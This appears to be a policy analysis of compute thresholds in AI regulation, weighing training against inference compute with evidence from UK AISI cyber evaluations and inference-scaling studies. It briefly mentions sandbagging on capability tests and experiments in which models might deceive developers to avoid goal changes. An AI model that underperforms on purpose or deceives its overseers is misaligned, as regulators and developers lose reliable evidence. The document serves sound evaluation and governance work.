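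Erben and colleagues, the outside experts who advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, would leave inference out of the threshold because the threshold is aimed at developers, and they think other people decide how much inference to use. After a developer releases a model, another company may have it reason at length, or sample many answers and keep the best. The experts grant that a measure combining training compute with downstream inference might be useful in some contexts, but they don't say which.

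Their position follows from a broader rule that computation counts only if it contributes directly to the parameters of the released model. They apply the same rule to ensembles, in which several models answer a question and software picks or combines the results. An ensemble changes no parameters, so they would not add up its members' training compute, and they doubt that it can do much that none of its members could. Recital 111 of the AI Act similarly counts activities intended to improve a model's capabilities "prior to deployment".

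The argument is convincing for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the parameters, it can't see how long other people run the model or stop them from running it longer. Holding the developer responsible for other people's choices would be unfair, and the developer could not comply with a duty to report them.

This argument is much weaker when the developer also runs the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1 reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. The company that sells access to such a model decides which reasoning settings to offer and where to cap them. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples offers a low setting of 2,000 tokens and a high one of 20,000. The customer picks between them, but the developer sets the tenfold range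 and knows the maximum before anyone sends a request. In internal deployment there is no downstream party, because the developer is also the user.

The downstream argument is mostly about who should report, because whoever runs a model can count its tokens. For many of the most capable models, that is the developer, a cloud company or both.

### Knowing the figure before release

Heim and Koessler want the first filter to use only measures that regulators can obtain easily and early. In their view, this rules out capability evaluations and, before deployment, the number of users. Total inference compute has the same problem as user numbers, because nobody knows at release what it will be.

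Inference is also more scattered than training. According to Caputo, AI development was relatively transparent, predictable and centralised for regulators when pre-training drove progress. A company that wanted a much better model needed huge quantities of chips and energy, and governments could track both. Erben and colleagues expect the largest clusters to be useful mainly for training, because companies can spread inference efficiently over smaller sites in different places.

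Late information is a serious problem for a threshold but acceptable in a report, just as companies report their sales after the year has ended. The Digital Services Act already goes further by imposing duties on platforms once they reach a certain number of users, which happens only after launch. Heim and Koessler themselves suggest combining training compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models.

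Some inference figures are also available early. The developer knows the compute per token once it has settled the model's design, can run a benchmark before release, and chooses the maximum reasoning budget when it launches the service. Only actual compute per task and total compute depend on what users later do. The early training figure also has limits. Erben and colleagues concede that the information available just before pre-training may have little value for assessing risk, because the model doesn't exist yet.

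Another attraction of reporting only training compute is simplicity. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes training compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. But its defenders have already had to revise the definition. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, and not fine-tuning. They argued that researchers had established scaling laws for pre-training, that fine-tuning used little compute, and that downstream developers fine-tuned models too often for anyone to keep measuring it. A year later, in a Joint Research Centre study, Heim and his co-authors recommended counting all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters.

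Adding inference compute to the training total would complicate that total further, which is a good reason not to merge the two figures. Reporting inference compute separately would leave the training total unchanged.

### Models that the threshold misses

The case for training compute thresholds doesn't require them to catch every dangerous model. Around the time of GPT-4, Transformer replied to doubters that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, even if smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. If that pattern holds, dangerous abilities would probably appear first in models above the threshold.

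OpenAI's small reasoning models count against this view. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, and that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects a few months after o1 appeared. They doubt that either small model took 10^26 operations to train. But OpenAI was already well known, and a regulator watching its largest models would have noticed the small ones.

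Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act also lets the European Commission deal with such cases by designating models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on this power to argue that regulators need not lower the threshold as smaller models improve. The threshold can stay simple, and officials can deal with exceptions one at a time.

This argument is stronger against counting inference compute toward the threshold than against requiring developers to report it. The Commission needs evidence about a model to designate it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may look ordinary in tests that allow one short answer per question but much stronger in a service that allows 100 long attempts. Officials who know only its training compute have no particular reason to investigate it. If the developer also had to report how much inference compute its tests used and its service allows, the difference might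 give them a reason.

California's regulators have no such power, since only the legislature can change which models SB 53 covers.

### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, is the best-known sceptic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay and repeats its main recommendations.

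Hooker first cites small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She credits better data, better training methods and techniques used after training, such as letting a model look up documents.

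These comparisons use parameter counts, but a small model can have more training compute than a large one. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 176 billion parameters would take less if it were trained on fewer than about 680 billion tokens. Some of Hooker's examples may therefore show only that parameter count is a bad measure. Her leaderboard trend is harder to dismiss, since it agrees with the separate finding that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

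Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point is expensive. She concludes that any exact cutoff has little scientific support.

The American threshold for biological models illustrates her point. It was 10^23 operations, and a model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold but did not appear distinctly riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

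Hooker's remaining objections concern what a count of operations measures. Two models can have identical training compute even if only one has had safety training. Commercial products often pass a request through several models in turn, and regulators have not said whether to add those models' compute together. Thresholds also exclude computation done after training. Hooker cites the same estimate as Heim and Koessler, that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler accept that this is a significant gain but still prefer to count only pre-training compute. Hooker thinks these techniques can dramatically change a model's risk without changing its training compute.

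### The replies to Hooker

Erben and colleagues answer Hooker point by point. They defend a threshold, so the last column shows how far each objection also applies to a report of inference compute that triggers no further requirements.

| Hooker's objection | Erben and colleagues' reply | Force against a plain report |
|---|---|---|
| The link between compute and capability is uncertain | The Commission can designate capable models below the threshold | Some: the figure can prompt questions but can't measure danger |
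| Nobody has justified 10^25 or 10^26 | Aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models | None: a report needs no cutoff |
| The rules don't say how to count operations | Require two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data | Full: an undefined figure is useless in a report too |
| Data and methods matter as well as training compute | Adjust the threshold as they improve | Some: the figure needs other information beside it |
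| Fixed thresholds go out of date | Keep the threshold under continual review | None |

The fourth reply addresses better data but not inference. Elsewhere in the study, the experts acknowledge that more inference may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities, but they set this aside as a downstream matter. So they accept much of Hooker's point and disagree about whose responsibility inference is. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed inference among the ways a model's risk can change without additional training.

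Heim and Koessler reply more generally that Hooker lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misrepresents the laws that use them. A filter can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, which is a fair defence against her claim that the number of operations doesn't indicate a model's final performance. But it doesn't address her concern about false negatives, the capable small models that nobody examines because they fall below the threshold.

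The two sides disagree less about fixed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues suggest a relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Hooker would instead select the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several measures, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income.

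Hooker's alternative would need more reporting than the present system. Identifying the top tenth of the year's models requires information about the rest, so she bases the percentile on annual reports. She also asks for standard ways to count operations. If inference can transform a model's risk, as she argues, an index that left it out would have the same fault she finds in training thresholds. Her critique is a strong case against using a single compute figure to decide which models are dangerous, and it gives some support to collecting inference figures alongside other evidence.

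### Testing capabilities instead

Capability tests are a closer measure of what regulators care about than compute is. A model that scored above a benchmark threshold would fall under the heavier rules, however much compute its developer had used. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 takes this approach to cyber capabilities, using classified tests.

Erben and colleagues see several weaknesses in such thresholds. Scores change with the wording of a prompt and how testers have the model reason. Most benchmarks cover a narrow subject, and a model may fail a task that it could do with better prompting. A developer can deliberately train a model to do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or deploy a different version from the one it tested. The experts think a varied set of benchmarks with standard prompts would reduce some of these problems.

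A more basic difficulty, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that specialists don't agree on which properties are dangerous. Some experiments suggest that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but specialists dispute whether the results predict behaviour in ordinary use. One purpose of regulation is to gather evidence on such questions. A rule that applied only to models with known dangerous properties would start too late to do that.

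Regulators who relied on capability tests would still need information about inference. A model may fail a test with one attempt per problem and pass with 100. If the law set a passing score but no inference budget, a developer could keep its model below that score by testing it with short answers. The law would have to prescribe the budget or require the developer to state it. A budget in tokens and attempts would usually be enough, so capability tests reduce the need for a figure in FLOP more than the need for disclosure.

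### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers and stop classifying models. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) The law would cover any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced AI systems.

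Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this because they expect training compute to become harder to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. If models keep learning while people use them, counting all of that compute as training would put so many models above a threshold that it would no longer be useful for distinguishing between them. And if a regulated model discovered a far more efficient design, which its developer then used to train a new model below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the duties attached to the old model also apply to the new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that these questions are unanswerable, but American states might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

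They also judged in 2025 that inference compute would contribute about as much as training compute to the capabilities of leading models, at least for the time being. They see this as a reason to stop using models' properties as a trigger. Adding another property would only make the definition longer.

A spending trigger would roughly cover inference if its wording included inference costs. By Epoch AI's somewhat speculative estimates, the compute spending counted for Anthropic in 2025 would be $4.1 billion under a trigger limited to research and development, and $6.8 billion under one that also included inference. Regulators would not have to convert tokens into training operations or assign the inference to a particular model.

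Spending is also hard to define. Erben and colleagues object to thresholds based on a single model's training cost because it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. They also note that such a threshold might need adjusting as compute gets cheaper. An annual company-wide total avoids some of these problems because nobody has to divide shared costs among models. Accountants would still have to separate AI research from other engineering, and a large firm could exceed the threshold by spending heavily on AI products that pose little danger.

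The more serious gap in company-based rules is that they could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Hooker's evidence that small models are improving quickly suggests this could happen, and a developer can cut its costs further by training on a larger model's answers. The rules could also miss a company that runs someone else's open-weight model at great length, since it might do no AI research at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for rules about models and uses as well. Their approach works best if the worst risks come first from the companies that spend the most.

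*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the main frameworks for advanced AI have similar requirements but differ in what they govern. California and New York, for instance, combine training compute with company revenue. Revenue is an odd measure for internal deployment, since a company could run thousands of research agents for months before it sold anything they helped to make.

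Company-based rules are an alternative to compute thresholds, but they are compatible with reporting inference compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the main task of regulation for now may be to help governments and the public understand what the leading developers are doing, and they do not specify the exact duties. A company-based law could require each covered company to report how much inference compute it used to serve customers and how much it used for its own research. This requirement would fit better in such a law than in one about individual models, because internal agents may use several models in one project.

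### Objections to a plain report

The objection about counting is just as strong when the reported figure has no automatic consequences, because the law would still have to say which operations to include. Confidentiality, cost and verification also remain issues, although an error in the figure would matter less.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies one more reason to find ways to use less compute, to avoid scrutiny. A threshold on training compute alone also rewards companies for moving compute into inference. Including inference would remove that reward, but it might discourage developers from having their models check their own answers for errors or dangerous content. A reporting duty puts little pressure on companies to change how they use compute if the reports have no consequences and companies believe it will stay that way.

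Opponents of a reporting duty might not believe a promise that the figures would never trigger regulation. Hooker quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's view that the numbers in President Biden's executive order had huge "signaling power", and thinks they probably influenced the EU. Once a regulator had collected inference figures for several years, a legislature might be tempted to use them to set a threshold. By then, companies expecting the threshold might have arranged their services to report low numbers. A law could forbid using the figures as a trigger, but a later law could remove the ban. This objection is a guess about politics, but a reasonable one given the history of the order's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

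Governments also have few staff who could interpret the reports. Hooker describes a severe shortage of technical staff and asks officials to state which risks they are trying to reduce before they commit the staff they have. Microsoft similarly complained that the EU's inference item lacked clear regulatory value. These objections are strongest against a single annual total, from which an official could learn very little, and weakest against a question with an obvious use, such as whether a developer's safety tests allowed as much inference as its customers can buy.

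Finally, the downstream argument still holds for open-weight models. A reporting duty on developers would not cover inference that people run on their own machines, including anyone who wants to use heavy inference without a company watching. Caputo's suggestion that cloud companies report unusually large amounts of inference would cover people who rent chips but not those who own them.

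## How much inference compute changes what a model can do

Training compute remains an adequate first filter if extra inference adds little to a model's abilities. If it adds a lot, regulators also need to know which models gain. Extra ability in the largest models weakens the filter little, because the law already covers them. The filter fails if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can use heavy inference to do something dangerous that would otherwise require a model trained with compute above the threshold.

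### How a model makes use of more compute

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it can solve a problem with many steps only by writing down intermediate results and building on them. Longer reasoning lets it take more steps, and find a mistake and start again. A longer run helps an agent in a similar way, because it can try a command, read the error message and try something else. But a model that never learned a fact is unlikely to produce it by writing for longer.

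Repeated attempts help because a model's answers vary. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then after k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but the user must then find the right answer among the 100. This is easy if a program can test the answers. Without a way to test them, the user may be hardly better off than with a single attempt. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely when the model is right 1% of the time.

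Search applies the same idea to partial solutions. The system scores them, drops the poor ones and devotes its compute to the most promising, as AlphaGo Zero did with moves in Go. This requires a way to judge a solution before it is complete.

All of these methods work best when something other than the model's own judgement can show whether an answer is right. Tests can check a program, and an attack on a computer either gets in or doesn't. Medical advice has no such test, and a laboratory procedure can take weeks to try out.

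### Exchange rates from before reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training. Their figures are the source of the range that Ord cites and of the conversion rule that Pistillo and Villalobos later proposed for the legal threshold. They analysed published results on several techniques and ran their own tests on programs that play the board game Hex. The rates they expected, relative to models like GPT-4, depend on the kind of task:

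| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

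Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics. The difference depended mostly on how easily answers could be checked. When checking was easy, repeated attempts could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute, but this took a million times as much inference compute. When checking was hard, they could make up for only a tenfold cut, with about 28 times as much inference compute.

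The Hex results show that the rate can also change with a model's strength. For weak players, a 40-fold increase in search replaced a tenfold increase in training. For strong players, a 13-fold increase in search replaced a 40-fold increase in training. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other.

Savings from different techniques don't simply add up, since two techniques may fix the same errors. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could usually save at most two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. They also warned that the possible saving depends on how much inference compute a model already uses. GPT-4 answered without long reasoning, so it had a lot to gain from more inference compute. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning by default already has some of that gain, so applying the 2023 rates to it would count that part twice.

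A year later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result of any system at the time was 43%. In many of their tests, each doubling of the number of attempts raised the share of problems solved by a similar amount.

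After 250 attempts, 44% of the faults were still unsolved. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. The model evidently had a fair chance on some faults and almost none on others, so its average score is a poor guide to how much repetition will help. Brown and colleagues could count a fault as fixed if any attempt worked, because automatic tests identified the successful ones. They say that gains from repetition translate directly into better performance only in areas like coding and formal proofs, where software can check the answers.

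### Tests that change only the budget

Newer models usually reason for longer and are better trained, so comparing them with older ones can't show how much the extra inference compute contributed. Testing the same model with different amounts of inference compute provides better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published much of this evidence.

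In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They ran each model five times on every task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and when its context grew too long, a summary replaced the older text. The researchers compared performance at the token budget that testers usually allow with performance at a larger one, counting input, output and reasoning tokens together.

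| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
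| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the larger budget was only 37% above the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure averages models that differed widely and comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more would add eight points to a model's score.

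Telling the models whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools for checking their own work. Allowing resubmissions raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On FrontierMath, the feedback made no statistically clear difference. This may be because the models could run code, which let them find many of their own errors.

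Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer. When they scored the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A patient asking for advice would not benefit from a good answer that the model later replaced, but an attacker trying to break into a computer would benefit from any successful attempt, because the attacker can see which one worked.

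The way a token budget is divided also affects what a model can do. When the researchers split the same number of tokens across ten separate attempts instead of using them in one long run, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with the divided budget. FrontierMath problems seem to depend more on a long run than on repeated attempts.

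### Cyber tests at larger budgets

The largest gains with clear relevance to safety are in cybersecurity. AISI runs a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a test system. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular and published in March 2026, reports that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a malicious user could easily afford them. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

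AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the best models in mid-2026 was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

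The 14-hour figure is the less certain of these. In May, the longest task in the set took an expert an estimated 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models had been tested on, unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from May, explains that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the limit, reliably solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and that without the limit it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

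These cyber tasks are probably close to the best case for extra inference, because they are easy to check. AISI notes that some software work may not benefit in the same way, based on results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. None of the seven sets of tasks in AISI's wider study covers chemical or biological weapons. If help with such weapons is more like medical advice than like programming, extra inference might not improve it much. Ord's concern that someone could use heavy inference to acquire a chemical weapon is reasonable, but the cyber results are weak evidence for it.

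AISI also found that the compute an agent needs rises steadily with the length of the task. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. A larger token budget therefore helps partly by letting the model finish. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even the most capable model would have failed under a lower limit.

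### Whether high inference costs last

Heavy inference undermines the training threshold less if few people can afford it. Ord has argued that the expense will persist. Companies pay for training once and spread the cost over all their users, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model. He thinks that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. On this view, each new ability comes with a large running cost.

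Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from February, accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first but argues that they don't stay expensive. Smaller models come to match larger ones, models come to reason in fewer tokens, and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

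Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about the returns to reinforcement learning. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI thinks a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes are too little evidence for this conclusion, and it expects that training methods have improved since.

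Estimates of how fast costs fall vary enormously. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median fall was 73-fold per year. A weighted average gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying score level. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given level of performance fell very rapidly, in subjects from general knowledge to software engineering. Epoch AI's lower estimate is probably safer for difficult work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which would make costs appear to fall faster than they do.

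The nonprofit Redwood Research questions how much inference scaling has occurred. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model can cost more to run because it is doing a larger task, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. In a separate analysis of METR's data, it estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their abilities, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That share has not increased as the tasks have grown longer.

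Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the newest abilities may always be expensive while each ability quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of the most advanced models even as cheaper ones catch up. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a task that takes 100 times the normal inference today will cost as much in two to three years as an ordinary request does now. High costs would therefore delay wide access to an ability but not prevent it. In the meantime, access would go to those with a few tasks valuable enough to justify the cost, including the developers themselves. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to have more capable versions of their models for internal use than they could afford to offer to the public.

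### Whether weaker models catch up

Most of the evidence suggests that strong models gain at least as much from extra inference as weak ones. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. The later models mainly solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. But a model's age is only a rough guide to its training compute, because a newer model's advantage may come from better methods.

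Ruiloba Portilla sorted public benchmark results by training compute and found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. To score 70% on a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of those figures is 14, or about 1.2 orders. Either value fits the range from 2023. The ratio would probably be smaller in FLOP, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates, and most of the training compute figures for closed models are estimates made by outsiders.

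OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because the company released them on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget Ruiloba Portilla examined. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, additional tokens raised its score about five times as fast as the smaller model's. On an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. More inference compute therefore seems to widen a heavily trained model's lead on hard tasks and narrow it on easier ones.

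AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks under the same token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, and still matched it when AISI raised the limit to 50 million. On the 32-step test "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

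Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a stronger open model, got further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, all with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven of ten.

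An attacker who can make repeated attempts might care little about that difference. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, 12 attempts give it about a 70% chance of at least one success, roughly the same as a single attempt by the best model. The weaker model would then match the stronger one by using about ten times as much inference. However, one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence for a 10% success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders, whereas a real company would probably notice 11 failed attacks.

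Repeated attempts wouldn't obviously help Kimi K3 on the harder test in the same assessment, which required models to turn known faults in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control, meaning they could run any code they chose, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. If its chance of success on such a task is close to zero, a hundred attempts will probably all fail.

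Low prices make repeated attempts more attractive. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. But it got less far on the network than an older mid-range model from Anthropic, and AISI's figures don't show whether it had even a 1% chance per attempt.

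How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to find the most advanced models, as in the AI Act, training compute still works fairly well, because extra inference has not let models with far less training overtake them on hard tasks. A regulator may instead want to find every model that can carry out a certain kind of attack. The capability needed for that attack stays fixed while models trained with less compute improve, so a model below the threshold can reach it while still far behind the frontier. On AISI's cyber tasks, more inference compute has let models complete some tasks they had previously failed.

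### Testing models on both sides of the threshold

None of these studies compares models just below a legal threshold with models just above it on dangerous tasks at the same inference budgets. AISI's comparison of open and closed models comes closest, but it groups models by whether their parameters are public rather than by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the two gpt-oss models took about 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so they differ clearly in training compute but are both below the European threshold.

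A direct test would use several models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and several trained with more, all released at about the same time to limit differences in training methods. Testers would switch off safeguards, which could make a capable model look weak. They would give every model the same tools and the same range of budgets, from one short attempt up to the most a well-funded attacker could spend. They would need to match budgets in FLOP or dollars as well as in tokens, since a larger model uses more operations per token. They would compare long runs with repeated attempts, and compare results on tasks that software can and can't check.

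Testers can use a single long run to see whether an agent would have succeeded within any smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, does this by recording the cost as each run proceeds. The method works because the agents don't know their cost limit and so can't adjust their behaviour to it. At AISI's average of $10 a run, testing ten models five times on each of its 71 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $35,000.

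If the models below the threshold stopped improving well short of the dangerous level, even with the largest inference budgets, training compute would adequately screen for that danger, and inference figures would add little. If some of them reached that level at a cost an attacker could afford, regulators would need to know how much inference each developer had allowed in its tests. The result could easily differ between cyber attacks and biological weapons. Determining which models fall below the threshold may be harder than paying for the test, because many developers don't publish their training compute and outside estimates are least useful close to the threshold, though the EU's AI Office can request the developers' own figures.

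## How much inference is already counted as training

A separate report on inference compute provides less new information if the training figure already includes much of that compute. Developers now run their models extensively during training to produce answers and data that the same model or a later one learns from. Under the European Commission's guidelines, most of this inference counts towards the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a developer's training figure is a single total that doesn't separate the compute used to run models from the compute used to update them.

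### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Most inference during training happens in reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. They repeat the following cycle many times:

1. The developer gives the current model a problem, such as a programming task with automatic tests.
2. The model writes several answers, often with long reasoning. This is ordinary inference, and the parameters stay fixed.
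3. A program or another model scores each answer.
4. The developer runs some or all of the answers through the model again and adjusts its parameters, so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.
5. The updated model attempts the next set of problems.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on one in every k tokens that the model generates, then:

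generation's share of the compute = 2k / (2k + 6)

Generation takes 25% of the compute if the developer trains on every answer, and 77% if it trains on one answer in ten.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples makes ten attempts of 20,000 tokens at each of a million problems. Generating the answers takes 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on all of them takes another 8.4 × 10^22, while training on the best tenth takes only 8.4 × 10^21. A developer who trains only on the best tenth therefore uses less compute overall, but inference makes up a larger share of it.

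The formula leaves out the compute used to score answers. Scoring a program by running its tests takes almost no compute by comparison. But if a second model of the same size reads every answer to grade it, inference rises to 40% of total compute when the developer trains on every answer and 87% when it trains on one in ten.

Generation takes a larger share of the chips' time than of their operations, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when updating the model. If they ran at 5% of peak during generation and 40% during updates, generation would take 73% of the time even if the developer trained on every answer. A company's claim that it used half its "compute" for reinforcement learning can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether it counted chip-hours or operations.

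### The Joint Research Centre study's test

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose counting an operation toward the training total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Answers the model writes during reinforcement learning meet the second condition, because they reflect what the model can do at that moment and would be less useful for training a different one.

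AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is a clear example of inference used in training. In its practice games, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11. The search therefore used about 540 times as much compute as the training, so counting only the training updates would have missed 99.8% of the total. According to Ord, DeepMind repeated the cycle of search and training about 1,160 times, over 29 million games, and the final network played at a professional level even without searching.

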